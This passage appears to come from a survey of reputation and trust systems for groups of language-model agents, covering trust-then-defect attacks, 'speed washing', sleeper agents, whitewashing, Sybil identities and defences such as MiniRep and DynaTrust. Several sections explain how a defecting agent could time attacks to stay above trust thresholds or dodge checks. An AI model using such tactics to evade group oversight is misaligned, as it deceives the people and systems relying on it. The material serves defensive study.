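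The guarantee covers only net damage, so an attacker can still carry out a trust-then-defect attack by making many good contributions and then one very harmful one. The harm can exceed the earlier benefit by no more than the starting allowance. Resnick and Sami chose this deliberately, since a fixed limit on the damage to each item would also prevent good raters from gaining influence over time.

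A group of agents could apply the same method to answers, but it would have to measure harm by value. In the opening example, suppose the agent's 18 good answers improved the group's results by the full $180. If the system counts harm in dollars, the agent can cost the group little more than $180 on the $10,000 question. If it counts each question as one unit, the agent has 18 units of credit and needs only one to get the $10,000 question completely wrong. The client would then lose $10,000 even though the theorem still holds in those units.

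The limiter also partly corrects for difficulty. An agent earns credit only for improving on the group's prediction, so it earns nothing for repeating a correct answer that everyone else has already given. But an agent that always answers first can still earn credit on easy questions.

The theorem assumes that the attacker controls no more than n identities and that the system eventually learns the user's true opinion, which for a group of agents means the right answer. It also counts only each rating's immediate effect, not its effect on later predictions. This would be a serious gap in a debate, where an agent can do harm by persuading others to give a wrong answer in their own names. Resnick and Sami also mention some technical conditions, which they describe as mild, on the attacker's strategies.

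This protection also makes the system ignore much of honest newcomers' early input. Suppose n is 100 and c is 1, so each rater starts with an allowance of 0.01, and a good rater's allowance grows by 10 per cent with every item. A good rater then needs 49 items to reach an allowance of 1. If the designer wants protection against 10,000 fake identities instead of 100, the starting allowance is a hundred times smaller, but the rater needs only about twice as many items, 97.

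Resnick and Sami proved that this logarithmic pattern holds in general. However long an honest rater stays, the limiter discards a total amount of their information that is at most proportional to log(n/c). They also proved that no system with the same guarantee can do fundamentally better in the worst case, because it takes many ratings to tell an informed rater from one guessing at random. If the number of fake identities is unlimited, any system with this guarantee must discard everything that honest raters contribute.

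### Records built at machine speed

A seller on a site such as eBay needs months of packing and posting to build a long record of small sales, whereas a language-model agent can answer small requests all day. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, use the term "speed washing" for building a record on many low-stakes transactions at machine speed and then exploiting that record in a single high-value one. They write that the record could take hours to build but do not report a measurement.

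Building a sufficient track record within hours seems realistic if enough work is available. At 30 seconds per task, one agent finishes 1,000 tasks in 8 hours and 20 minutes, and a hundred copies working under the same name finish them in five minutes. If each task is worth $10, this is enough to qualify the agent for a $10,000 job even under the cap described above. Clients would at least have received about $10,000 of good work first, whereas under a plain Beta score they might have received only $180.

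Agents' speed also makes delayed feedback more dangerous. In the simulated market, sellers had about two weeks to cheat before the first bad report arrived. An agent that can take on hundreds of costly jobs at once may need only a few minutes to cheat. A cap therefore has to count unfinished jobs against the allowance, as Basic Trunits does when it sets units aside. The system could also limit how much credit an agent can earn in a day or from one client, but honest newcomers would then have to wait longer.

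A language-model agent can often recognise the costly item from details in the request, such as the sum involved or the purpose of the work. Removing these details would make it harder for a dishonest agent to choose when to defect, but honest agents may need them to do the job well.

We can mostly only infer how language-model agents would behave in such an attack. The experiments by Ebrahimi, Lou, Zhou and their colleagues used benchmark questions that all counted equally. Chishti and colleagues and Hu and colleagues present arguments and designs but no experiments. None of this work tests agents that build a record on cheap or easy items and then defect on costly or hard ones. Kerr and Cohen measured the profits of sellers that followed fixed scripts, so their results show that the scoring rules can be exploited, but not how well a language model would exploit them.

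## Defences tested on agents that turn

Few researchers have tested language-model agents that earn trust first and defect later. Zhang and colleagues cite one example, a 2026 study by Park and colleagues in the *ETRI Journal*. In it, agents discuss a financial decision as a group, and some win their peers' trust before inserting fabricated information. Park and colleagues blame the group's failures, in their title, on social proof, the tendency to go along with what others appear to believe. Zhang and colleagues relate the study to reputation attacks but note that it does not explicitly target reputation.

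Their own tests of MiniRep measure the effect on computed scores more directly. In one, ten agents write computer programs. Three of them behave well for 30 tasks and then attack on each of the next 70. One of the group's possible scoring methods is TrueSkill, a rating system for players of online games. When the attackers ran on strong models, the accuracy of the group using TrueSkill fell from 77 to 51 per cent, little better than the 45 per cent from an equal vote. When they ran on weak models, accuracy didn't fall, probably because the attackers never earned ratings high enough to exploit.

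### Reacting to a sudden change

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu proposed TrustGuard in 2005 to protect decentralised networks from members that alternate between good and bad behaviour. Zhang and colleagues compare the way it updates trust to a PID controller, which can keep an oven at a set temperature. The controller responds to the current error, the accumulated past errors and how fast the error is changing. A track-record score based on the same idea depends on the latest results, the long-run average and any sudden change.

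Suppose an agent gets 95 of its first 100 questions right and then only five of the next ten. Its overall average falls only from 0.95 to 0.91. A rule that also subtracts the 0.45 drop in recent accuracy brings the score down to 0.46. A forgetting factor would also react quickly, but only by discarding the long record that makes the drop stand out.

This rule also penalises honest agents that have a bad run. An agent that is right 95 per cent of the time gets two or more questions wrong in about 9 per cent of ten-question periods, and the rule would cut its score each time. Comparing longer periods makes these false alarms rarer but gives an attacker more time before its score falls. However short the period, the rule reacts only after the first defection.

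### How MiniRep judges an answer before it counts

MiniRep adds a check that can work on the first defection. It examines each agent's current answer and adjusts the agent's weight before the group decides. The procedure for each task is as follows:

1. The system compares the current answers. An answer gains support if agents on other models agree with it. Agents in the same clone group, meaning agents that run on the same underlying model, count as one source.
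2. A small language model, which Zhang and colleagues trained to recognise correct answers, estimates whether each answer is right. This estimate normally makes up three quarters of the answer's quality score, and the support from other agents makes up the rest.
3. A detector looks for signs of an attack, such as an attempt to override instructions or a false claim that everyone agrees. It can block up to three of the ten answers.
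4. The system multiplies the weight that each agent has earned from its record by a factor that rises with the quality of the current answer and falls with suspicion. An agent whose answer is blocked normally keeps less than one hundred-thousandth of its earned weight.
5. It limits the total weight of each clone group. Three equally weighted agents on one model together get at most 1.11 times the weight of one of them, instead of three times.
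6. It selects seven of the ten agents, from at least three different models if possible. It then adjusts their weights for quality and applies the clone-group limit a second time, and combines their answers by weight.
7. Once the group's answer is fixed, the system updates the records for the next task.

The cap on clone groups is similar to Shapley and Grofman's suggestion of giving each bloc of voters who err together a single weight. The cap requires information about which model each agent runs on, which Zhang and colleagues assume a registry provides.

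The record has separate entries for long-term and recent quality. Long-term quality is an average over all the agent's valid answers, combined with a cautious starting value of 0.30 that counts as much as twelve answers. Recent quality moves 30 per cent of the way towards a worse result but only 8 per cent of the way towards a better one. If it stands at 0.90 and the next answer scores 0.10, it drops to 0.66, and the agent then needs 19 answers scoring 0.90 to bring it back to 0.85. Long-term quality barely changes after one bad answer, so the system treats a gap between the two entries as a sign that something has changed and lowers the agent's weight.

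A blocked answer also starts a three-task cooldown, during which the system considers the agent for the group of seven only after the others. Two of the penalties during this period are enough to cut its weight to less than one seven-thousandth. The suspicion on its record fades faster after three acceptable answers in a row, but another bad answer resets the count. If an agent cannot produce a readable answer, the system leaves it out of the current vote but doesn't count the failure against its record.

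### Three attackers among ten agents

Zhang and colleagues built groups of ten agents from seven commercial models and made three agents in each group malicious. They used 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks: difficult problems from MATH, programming problems from HumanEval Pro, and short texts from GoEmotions whose emotions the agents have to name. For each benchmark, they combined four mixes of strong and weak models, four choices of which agents to corrupt, and seven attacks, for a total of 112 conditions.

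In five of the attacks, the malicious agents coordinate on a wrong answer or alter a detail in a correct one. Only the other two attacks begin with 30 tasks of good behaviour. In the on-off attack, all three malicious agents then defect on every remaining task, while in the adaptive attack only some do.

The experimenters generated the agents' answers once and gave the same stored answers to MiniRep and seven simpler methods. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means the agents never debated, so an attacker could not persuade anyone. All methods that keep records received the small model's quality estimates after each task, but only MiniRep could also use them before the group decided.

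Averaged over all the attacks on MATH, MiniRep was right 61.95 per cent of the time, and the best of the other methods, a plain Beta score, was right 54.37 per cent. MiniRep was better at choosing among answers whether or not some of the agents were hostile, so most of its lead has little to do with resisting attacks. Without any attack, MiniRep scored 66.75 per cent and the Beta score 55.25 per cent, a lead of 11.5 points that shrank to 7.6 under attack. The attacks lowered MiniRep's accuracy by 4.8 points on average and the Beta score's by only 0.9.

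MiniRep's lead also depends on which models the agents use. When all ten agents ran on weaker models, MiniRep scored 35.71 per cent on the attacked MATH tasks, slightly below the Beta score's 36.04. With seven agents on strong models and three on weak ones, it scored 76.57 per cent, compared with 65.75 for the Beta score. On GoEmotions, MiniRep identified the exact set of emotions slightly more often than any other method, but did slightly worse than the Beta score on a measure that gives partial credit. MiniRep also used a different rule from the other methods to combine the GoEmotions answers, so these results do not isolate the effect of its records.

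### When the attackers first earn a record

The most detailed results for the two attacks that begin with good behaviour come from HumanEval Pro, with seven agents running on strong models and three on weak ones. The table shows the percentage of problems that the group solved under the on-off attack. The smoothed average is a score that moves 15 per cent of the way towards each new result.

| Method | No attack | Strong models corrupted | First random choice | Second random choice | Weak models corrupted |
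|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 83 | 45 | 46 | 45 | 48 |
| TrueSkill | 77 | 51 | 64 | 56 | 79 |
| Beta score | 79 | 75 | 76 | 75 | 80 |
| Smoothed average | 79 | 77 | 77 | 78 | 80 |
| EigenTrust, adapted | 79 | 78 | 81 | 79 | 79 |
| MiniRep | 79 | 81 | 82 | 82 | 81 |

The attack badly damaged the equal vote and, in three of the four cases, TrueSkill. The Beta score lost at most four points and EigenTrust at most one. MiniRep did best in all four cases, but it had little room to improve on these simpler methods because they had lost so little.

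The adaptive attack did even less harm. An equal vote still solved between 78 and 81 per cent of the problems, compared with 83 per cent without an attack. The experimenters used MiniRep's records to choose which agents would defect, then applied the same plan to every method. This made the attack harder for MiniRep to resist, but it also means no other method faced an adaptive attack designed for it.

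Over the eight cases, four for each attack, MiniRep beat the best other method five times, by 1 to 3 points, tied twice and lost once, by 3 points. One point is one problem out of a hundred. This comparison is strict because the best other method may differ from case to case. MiniRep's advantage over any single method is somewhat clearer. It averaged 81.25 per cent, compared with 79.75 for EigenTrust and 77.5 for the Beta score.

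Zhang and colleagues don't claim that these differences are statistically significant. All eight cases use the same 100 problems, so the five wins are not independent confirmations. MiniRep even solved two or three more problems under the on-off attack than without an attack, so a difference of that size can arise without better resistance to attacks. Removing the attackers may have changed which of several honest programs MiniRep picked.

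### Why simple records did so well

The plain Beta score did surprisingly well for a method that never discounts old results. In an earlier example, an agent with 50 good answers had to fail 51 times before its Beta score dropped below 0.5. But in these tests an attacker loses its influence much sooner, because the methods that keep records use only the seven highest-ranked agents.

Suppose an attacker and an honest agent each have 27 good results and three bad ones, so both score 0.875. If the attacker then fails twice while the honest agent succeeds twice, their scores become 0.82 and 0.88. The attacker's score is still far above 0.5, but it now ranks below the honest agent. Once it ranks below seven others, it loses its vote. The test groups contained exactly seven honest agents, so this rule could remove all the attackers without removing anyone else, but a real group would rarely know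 how many attackers to expect.

The rule for choosing a program also limits what an attacker can do. The system runs every submitted program on a few public examples that come with each problem. A program gets 2 points for passing all the examples, at most 1.25 from the agents' weights, and up to 0.25 from a check of its form. A program that passes every example therefore always outscores one that passes none, regardless of the agents' records. All the methods in the table, including the equal vote, use this rule, so they all already check the current answer to some extent.

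The equal vote probably did badly because the rule also rewards identical programs. If three attackers submit the same faulty program and it passes the examples, their votes add up. Honest agents often write different correct programs, which splits their votes. A track record helps by removing the attackers from the vote.

The results are less informative about a brief attack. When strong models were corrupted, the on-off attack turned six correct results out of 70 attacked tasks into wrong ones for the Beta score, and one for MiniRep. It is unclear how many of those errors came at the start, when the attackers' records were at their best. Every task counts equally, so a group that failed only on the first attacked task would lose one point out of a hundred, even if that task were the only one that mattered and the attacker had achieved its aim.

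The on-off agents also never return to giving good answers, although a patient attacker might defect once and then behave well until its record recovers. Zhang and colleagues note that they did not test attacks in a debate over several rounds, or attackers that know how the checking models work and write their answers to pass.

### DynaTrust's jury and replacement agents

DynaTrust, the defence by Li and colleagues against sleeper agents, gives every agent full trust, a score of 1.0, at the start. Its main protection is a check on each instruction that one agent sends to another:

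1. A small local model screens the instruction. If the instruction is clearly harmless, the system passes it on.
2. If the instruction looks doubtful or harmful, the system forms a jury of agents whose roles fit the subject and whose trust scores are high enough.
3. Each juror rates how likely the instruction is to be harmful and how confident it is. A rating above 0.85 counts as a vote to block.
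4. The system weights each vote by the juror's trust score multiplied by its confidence, then decides whether to block the instruction.
5. It records the result for the agent that sent the instruction. A failure counts much more than a success, and both can count more in critical work such as writing code.
6. If an agent's trust score falls below 0.3, the system disconnects it and starts a replacement with the same role, an empty memory and a clean trust record.

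Suppose three jurors have trust scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. Multiplying each juror's trust score by their confidence gives vote weights of 0.81, 0.40 and 0.54. If only the first juror votes to block, blocking gets 46 per cent of the total weight.

A sleeper agent with a good record can sit on such a jury and help decide which messages get through. Li and colleagues assume most selected jurors are honest, but acknowledge that a coordinated group could get past the check if it dominated one subject area.

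Replacing the agent removes the cause if an outsider took it over by planting something in its memory, because the replacement starts with an empty memory. But if someone trained the underlying model to misbehave when it sees a trigger, a replacement on the same model will respond to the same trigger.

### How often DynaTrust stopped an attack

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on groups of agents that write code, using four existing multi-agent frameworks and five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Five out of six inputs were ordinary programming tasks from HumanEval. The rest came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and caused a sleeper agent to insert harmful instructions or code.

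On average, DynaTrust stopped 92.4 per cent of the attacks, against 48.7 per cent for AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each interaction separately. DynaTrust wrongly flagged 2.2 per cent of the harmless tasks. The groups completed 84.9 per cent of the ordinary tasks, compared with 85.4 per cent without any defence. A stricter version that removed an agent after a single failed check stopped slightly more attacks, 94.8 per cent, but it wrongly flagged 15.3 per cent of the harmless tasks, and the groups completed only 66.5 per cent of the ordinary tasks.

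The researchers also switched off parts of the system to see what each contributed. The next table shows the results, averaged over the twenty combinations of framework and model.

| Version | Attacks stopped | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First screening only | 7% | 1% |
| Jury only | 41% | 15% |
| Everything except changing trust scores | 80% | 7% |
| Complete system | 92% | 2% |

Letting the trust scores change raised the share of attacks stopped by about 12 percentage points and cut false alarms by about two thirds. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that using an agent's record works better than checking current messages alone, though the system can stop most of these attacks without the record.

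A trust record can be slow to exclude an attacker, as a longer run of 100 turns shows. Li and colleagues placed 20 attacks among the turns. The sleeper agent's trust score dropped sharply at some of its attacks, such as those at turns 7 and 34, but partly recovered during the harmless turns in between. It fell below 0.3 only at turn 69, when the system replaced the agent. Until then, the group depended on the screening model and the jury to stop each harmful instruction.

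An agent that attacks rarely enough could avoid isolation altogether. If a failure counts ten times as much as a success, an agent that attacks in one of every six interactions settles at a score of 0.33, just above the limit. A harsher penalty would catch it, but would also harm honest agents, as described earlier.

The sleeper agents in these tests attacked when they met a preset trigger. The tests therefore don't cover an agent that chooses when to attack, whether by waiting for its score to peak, watching how close it is to the limit, or holding out for the most valuable task.

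The harmful content also made the attacks easier to recognise. A screening model may detect a request for something dangerous, but a trust-then-defect attacker may only need to give a plausible wrong number. DynaTrust's jury rates harmful intent and does not directly test whether an answer is correct.

### Checks on every message

Two other systems combine agents' records with a judgement of their current behaviour. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, look for signs of unreliable messages in the attention patterns of the model that reads them. Attention determines how much each part of a text influences the model's next step. They found that these patterns differ between acceptable messages and those that are false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. They trained a simple statistical model to recognise each of the six faults from the patterns,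 using Llama 3.1 as the reader in their main example.

The system rejects a message if any of the six models rates it too risky. It also records the time of every violation, so an operator can calculate an agent's violation rate over any chosen period. For an agent that turns, that rate depends heavily on the period. If an agent sends 100 acceptable messages and then ten bad ones, its violation rate is 9 per cent over the whole record but 50 per cent over the last 20 messages. The system judges each new message on its own, so an agent's good record doesn't help the message pass. The record is for identifying agents that the group should restrict or remove.

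*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes RAPS for groups without a central controller. RAPS gives each agent its own "local watchdog", which keeps a probability estimate of how reliable each of the other agents is and uses it to isolate malicious ones. Because each agent keeps its own estimates, no single record-keeper can corrupt the whole group. However, agents may form different estimates of the same attacker, which can delay detection, as it did in Kerr and Cohen's simulated market.

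### How much the record adds to a check

MiniRep's results don't show how much of its accuracy comes from its records, because Zhang and colleagues did not test a version that checked the current answers but gave every agent the same history. They note that their scores compare complete systems, not individual parts.

MiniRep's formulas give an agent's record considerable influence, but the quality score of its current answer can outweigh the record because the system applies that score twice. Suppose one agent's answers have averaged 0.9 over 30 tasks, on both quality and estimated correctness, and another's have averaged 0.6. The first has about 22 times the second's earned weight, before any deduction for suspicion. If a typical answer scores 0.9 for quality, an answer that scores 0.1 cuts its agent's weight to about one eleventh when the system selects the seven voters, and to about one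 120th by the time it counts their votes. The first agent could therefore still get into the vote with a very poor answer, but it would then have less than a fifth of the second agent's weight if the second gave a typical answer.

Blocking an answer would remove almost all of its influence, but the detector misses most attacks. It flagged about 35 per cent of the malicious answers on MATH and 9 per cent on HumanEval Pro for the five kinds of attack it was trained on. The small model that estimates correctness rated 98 per cent of the malicious answers on MATH as poor. It also rated 45 per cent of the other answers as poor, though many of those may have been wrong. On HumanEval Pro, it rated only 31 per cent of the malicious answers as poor.

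The results on MATH suggest that MiniRep relies less than the Beta score on excluding attackers from the final vote, and gives their answers less weight once they are in it. At least one malicious answer reached the final vote on 51 per cent of the attacked tasks with MiniRep and 31 per cent with the Beta score. When that happened, a malicious answer matched the group's answer 26 per cent of the time with MiniRep and 41 per cent with the Beta score.

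Whether a check should override an agent's record depends on the accuracy of both. Suppose a check correctly classifies 90 per cent of right answers and 90 per cent of wrong ones. When it flags an answer as wrong, the odds that the answer is right fall by a factor of nine. An honest agent with an accuracy of 0.95 starts with odds of 19 to 1, so its flagged answers are still right about two times out of three. The table gives the chance that a flagged answer is right for other combinations, assuming that the check's errors are unrelated to the agent's.

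| Accuracy of the check | Agent right 50% of the time | Agent right 70% of the time | Agent right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 37% | 83% |
| 90% | 10% | 21% | 68% |
| 95% | 5% | 11% | 50% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% | 16% |

With a check of this kind, a flag should override an agent's record only if the check is more accurate than the agent. This rule works for honest agents but fails for a trust-then-defect attacker, whose record no longer predicts whether its current answer is correct. The better the attacker's record, the more readily the group will dismiss a correct warning.

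A group can protect itself by treating a flag as decisive whatever the agent's record, as MiniRep nearly does when it blocks an answer, but it then loses good answers. If the check is 90 per cent accurate and an honest agent is right 95 per cent of the time, the group would discard about two right answers for every wrong one. It could instead send flagged answers from trusted agents to a stronger model or a person when the stakes are high enough to justify the cost.

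The group can also use an agent's record to decide how much to check its work, but this gives an attacker another opening. If the system checks every answer from new agents and only one in ten from trusted agents, a trusted agent's defection has at least a 90 per cent chance of escaping the check. The group saves money on ordinary work but loses most of its protection against the agents with the most influence. Basing checks on the task's value as well as the agent's record would avoid some of this problem.

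A client choosing an agent for a long job, or deciding whether to give one access to a bank account, must decide before there is any work to check. The client can still inspect the work as it proceeds and limit what the agent may do, but the choice itself depends on the agent's record and whatever else the client knows about it.

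## Newcomers without a record and defectors who return under a new name

A client that chooses agents by their records has no basis for judging a new one. A reputation system has to solve this cold-start problem by giving every newcomer a starting score. An agent that has defected can get the same score through whitewashing, in which its operator abandons the bad record and registers the agent again under a new name.

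An attacker who returns under a new name regains trust at once if new agents start with a high score. Starting them with a low score shuts out honest newcomers, so established agents keep getting the work even if better ones have arrived.

### Starting scores in use

The credibility score of Ebrahimi and colleagues starts an unknown agent at 0.5, while DynaTrust, the defence by Li and colleagues, starts every agent at 1.0. The table compares them with the plain Beta score and MiniRep's long-term quality. The last column assumes that MiniRep rates each good answer at 0.9. For the credibility score, it assumes a learning rate of 0.1 and a newcomer with an equal share in a group of five that always answers correctly.

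| System | Starting score | Good answers needed to reach 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniRep | 0.30, counted as twelve answers | 24 |
| Credibility score | 0.5 | 17 |
| Beta score | 0.5 | 2 |
| DynaTrust | 1.0 | 0 |

The figure for the credibility score follows the update rule as printed in the paper. The paper's worked examples fit a different rule, under which an agent that always contributes exactly an equal share would stay at 0.5.

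How much influence a starting score gives a newcomer also depends on how the group weights votes. A newcomer at 0.5 has no influence if votes are weighted by log-odds, but if they are weighted by raw scores, the same newcomer beside four established agents at 0.8 has 14 per cent of the total weight before it has answered any questions.

DynaTrust's full initial trust makes sense when one developer has assembled the group and believes it to be sound. It would be dangerous in a group open to strangers, because a newcomer would rank above every established agent that had ever failed a check. DynaTrust also has a kind of re-entry built in, because the copy that replaces an expelled agent starts at 1.0 again.

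### Telling a good newcomer from a mediocre one

Ten answers are too few for a group to tell whether a newcomer is right 90 per cent of the time or 70 per cent. An agent that is right 70 per cent of the time has a 15 per cent chance of getting at least nine right, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time has a 26 per cent chance of getting eight or fewer.

To keep the chance of misjudging either kind of agent below 5 per cent, the group needs 41 scored answers and should accept the newcomer if at least 34 are right. It can often decide sooner by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Each right answer multiplies the odds that the agent is the better kind by 9/7, and each wrong one divides them by three. If the group starts with even odds and stops when they reach 19 to 1 either way, it needs roughly 20 to 25 answers on average. Smaller differences take many more answers to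 detect. Telling an agent that is right 99 per cent of the time from one that is right 95 per cent takes about 180 answers at the same error rates.

In a group where every agent answers every question, the system can collect a newcomer's answers without giving them any weight. This uses extra computation but carries no risk. If each job goes to a single agent, though, the group can learn about a newcomer only by relying on it. A client that always picks the agent with the highest score will stay with an established agent that is right 80 per cent of the time and never find out that a newcomer with a score of 0.5 is right 95 per cent of the time. The reputation filter by Lou and colleagues addresses this by giving a bonus to agents it has rarely tried.

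Such trials can be worthwhile even if most newcomers are worse than the established agent. Suppose one newcomer in four is right 90 per cent of the time and the others 70 per cent, while the established agent is right 80 per cent of the time. Giving a newcomer 41 jobs leads to about two more mistakes, on average, than giving them to the established agent. If the client keeps the newcomer only when it gets at least 34 right, the client will on average make up for those mistakes after about 100 further jobs. An attacker with a strong model would also pass, so the trial should use jobs where failure would do little harm.

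### When it pays to return

Whitewashing means using identities one after another, whereas Sybil identities are many identities that one party controls at the same time. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) treat them as separate threats in a textbook chapter on reputation systems. An attacker can combine them, but they call for different defences. Treating new identities badly enough deters whitewashing. Sybil identities can be harmful even if each has little influence, because their influence adds up.

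An operator gains from re-entry if

V(s₀) − c > V(s)

where s₀ is the starting score, s is the damaged score, c is the cost of a new identity, and V gives the value to the operator of holding an identity with a particular score.

Suppose a new identity is free, the operator compares agents only by their Beta scores, and the system counts each failure ten times. If an agent gives 18 good answers and then defects, its score falls to 19/30, or 0.63, which is still better than a newcomer's 0.5. A second defection lowers it to 19/40, or 0.475. From then on, the agent does better to return under a new name.

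The next table shows how this changes with the size of the penalty. A new identity needs eight good answers to reach 0.9, whatever the penalty.

| Weight of each failure | Score after one defection | Defection that takes the score below 0.5 | Good answers needed to get from one defection back to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 19th | 0 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 4th | 35 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 2nd | 80 |
| 20 | 0.475 | 1st | 170 |

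Harsher penalties therefore lead defectors to return under a new name sooner. They may do so even sooner than the comparison of scores suggests, because a new identity has no failures to offset. With failures counted ten times, the old name scores 0.63 after one defection and the new one scores 0.5. After one more good answer, the old name would score 0.645 and the new one 0.667. An operator that plans to stay for more than a round or two would do better to switch after the first defection than after the second.

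Defectors have less reason to return under a new name when scoring is lenient. With a forgetting factor of 0.9 and no extra penalty, the same agent's score drops from 0.90 to 0.81 after one defection. It then needs 17 good answers to reach 0.9, while a new identity needs 16. The old name has the higher score for the first ten of those answers and is only slightly behind after that, so the operator gains practically nothing by re-entering. The drawback, as before, is that the attacker can recover under its old name instead.

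The language-model experiments described so far do not test re-entry by an attacker or compare different starting scores. The closest measurement comes from Kerr and Cohen's simulated market, where cheating sellers who re-entered made more than twice an honest seller's profit under every system.

Hu and colleagues argue that the problem is worse for language-model agents than for people, because an operator can copy, replace or discard an agent at almost no cost. They conclude that reputation cannot govern such agents at all. They base part of their case on an economic result about cheap identities. They take this result to show that a reputation system must make identities costly, but the result itself is less discouraging.

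### The dues that newcomers pay

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how much cooperation a community can sustain if anyone can change names for free. In each round of their model, many players meet in random pairs, and each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players. Everyone can look up the full history of every name, but nobody can tell a newcomer from an old player with a new name.

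If names were permanent, players could follow a simple rule of cooperating with everyone except those who had broken it in the previous round, and nobody would gain by defecting. The rule fails when players can change names freely, because a player can defect, collect a payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer with whom everyone cooperates.

In theory, players could prevent this by agreeing to all stop cooperating as soon as anyone defects. But a single malicious player or accidental defection would then end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick assume that accidental defections happen at a small but constant rate.

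The arrangement that withstands mistakes requires newcomers to accept some losses at first. When a newcomer meets an established player in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the established player defects some of the time. Anyone who breaks the rules loses their good standing and starts again as a newcomer. The newcomer's losses only have to be large enough to cancel the gain from defecting. A player gains one extra unit by defecting, and a newcomer loses two units whenever an established player exploits them. Established players therefore need to exploit newcomers only about half the time if few players leave each round, or 58 per cent of the time if one in ten leaves.

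These dues cost the community something, because the newcomer loses more than the established player gains. Average payoff per round is

1 − α/(2 − α)

where α (alpha) is the share of players who leave each round, and 1 would be full cooperation. If players stay for ten rounds on average, α is 0.1 and the payoff is 0.95. If they stay for only four, it is 0.86. Cheap names therefore don't prevent cooperation, contrary to what Hu and colleagues suggest, but they make it more expensive where members come and go quickly.

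Friedman and Resnick also proved that no other stable arrangement does substantially better in a large population with occasional slips. The proof has two main steps:

1. Established players must expect to earn sufficiently more than newcomers. Otherwise, one of them could profit by defecting and returning under a new name.
2. The least wasteful way to create this difference is for established players to exploit newcomers, since part of what the newcomers lose goes to someone else. Other ways of making newcomers worse off destroy more value.

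Imposing dues only after a round in which somebody defected can spare true newcomers in a small group, but rarely in a large one. If 1,000 players each defect by mistake 1 per cent of the time, only about one round in 23,000 is free of defections, so newcomers would almost always face dues.

Two of the model's assumptions limit how well it applies to groups of agents. First, all players are equally able and reputation only motivates good behaviour, whereas a group of agents also needs records to find out who is competent. Second, a defection gains a player only about as much as one ordinary round. If a defection is worth 1,000 ordinary rounds, dues large enough to deter it would keep most honest newcomers from joining.

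Permanent names would make the dues unnecessary, and Friedman and Resnick show how to provide them without revealing anyone's identity. A trusted intermediary gives each person one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier per community. The person seals the new name in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not had an identifier in that community before, then signs the envelope too, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the paper inside. The intermediary never sees the name, but everyone else can see that the name is certified. Encryption can do the same electronically. People may still use ordinary names, but others will distrust those who do. For groups of agents, the identifier would have to belong to the operator, who could otherwise obtain one for each copy of an agent.

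### Many identities at once

The scheme relies on an intermediary that can tell people apart. Douceur concluded in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that the members of a network practically cannot do without one. Without some central authority, an attacker can always present several identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources and coordination.

Members who have no authority to consult can test a stranger directly. The only way for two identities to prove that they belong to different parties is to perform some task that one party could not perform alone, such as solving two hard computing puzzles within a time limit. This leaves two openings:

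- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as ρ members. If the test has to be easy enough for a laptop, an operator with the computing power of 100 laptops can register 100 agents.
- If the network does not test all identities at the same time, even a weak attacker can register any number. It passes the test under one name, then uses the same machine to pass it again under the next.

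Storage tests are a partial exception, because a member can keep asking for parts of the data that it gave a stranger to store. But a test works only if it takes up most of the stranger's storage, which leaves little for useful work.

Members can also accept a stranger if enough other members vouch for it. If the rule requires q members to vouch, a group of q attackers can vouch for any number of false identities. A single weak attacker can also exploit the rule if honest members run their tests at different times. The attacker shows a different name to each set of q members, and each set then vouches for that name. With 1,000 honest members and ten required to vouch, the attacker obtains 100 identities. A network that can tolerate one bad identity in three would then be safe only if at most one party in 300 was hostile.

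Douceur points out that some networks depend on an authority without saying so. One storage system identified its members partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on the body that allocates those addresses. An unrelated change in how internet addresses were assigned could have undermined the system's security. Many groups of agents may have a similar weakness if their protection depends on the checks another company makes when it opens accounts.

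The danger that new identities pose to a group depends on how the group turns scores into influence. In a vote weighted by raw scores, seven new identities at 0.5 outvote four established agents at 0.8, by 3.5 to 3.2. With log-odds weights, new identities at 0.5 have no influence, however many there are. The attacker then has to earn a record for each one, but its model can answer each question once and submit the answer under 100 names, so building 100 good records takes little more work than building one.

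### Scores built from members' ratings

If a system has no answer key and scores members by their ratings of each other, false identities can also raise each other's scores. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, or immune to this manipulation, except trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score.

A function is symmetric if a member's score depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the members are, so two members who swapped places in the network would also swap scores. This sounds like a basic requirement of fairness. PageRank, Google's well-known method for ranking web pages by their links, is symmetric.

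An attacker can exploit a symmetric reputation function by copying the network. Suppose a network has ten members and the attacker ranks sixth. The attacker registers ten more identities and has them rate each other exactly as the ten original members do. The network now has two identical halves, with nothing in the ratings to show which came first, and a symmetric function must give matching members the same score. The false copy of the top-ranked member therefore ties with the real one and outranks the other four members who used to rank above the attacker.

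In his lecture slides *Network Economics*, Loiseau (2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which the attacker may add only one extra identity. He also distinguishes value-Sybil-proof functions, where false identities cannot raise the attacker's score, from rank-Sybil-proof functions, where they cannot move the attacker past anyone else in the ranking.

A system has to treat some members as special to escape the theorem. EigenTrust does this with the members it trusts in advance. A system can also calculate each score from the viewpoint of the member requesting it, so that each member sees different scores. Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* says full personalisation of this kind is necessary for a Sybil-proof system.

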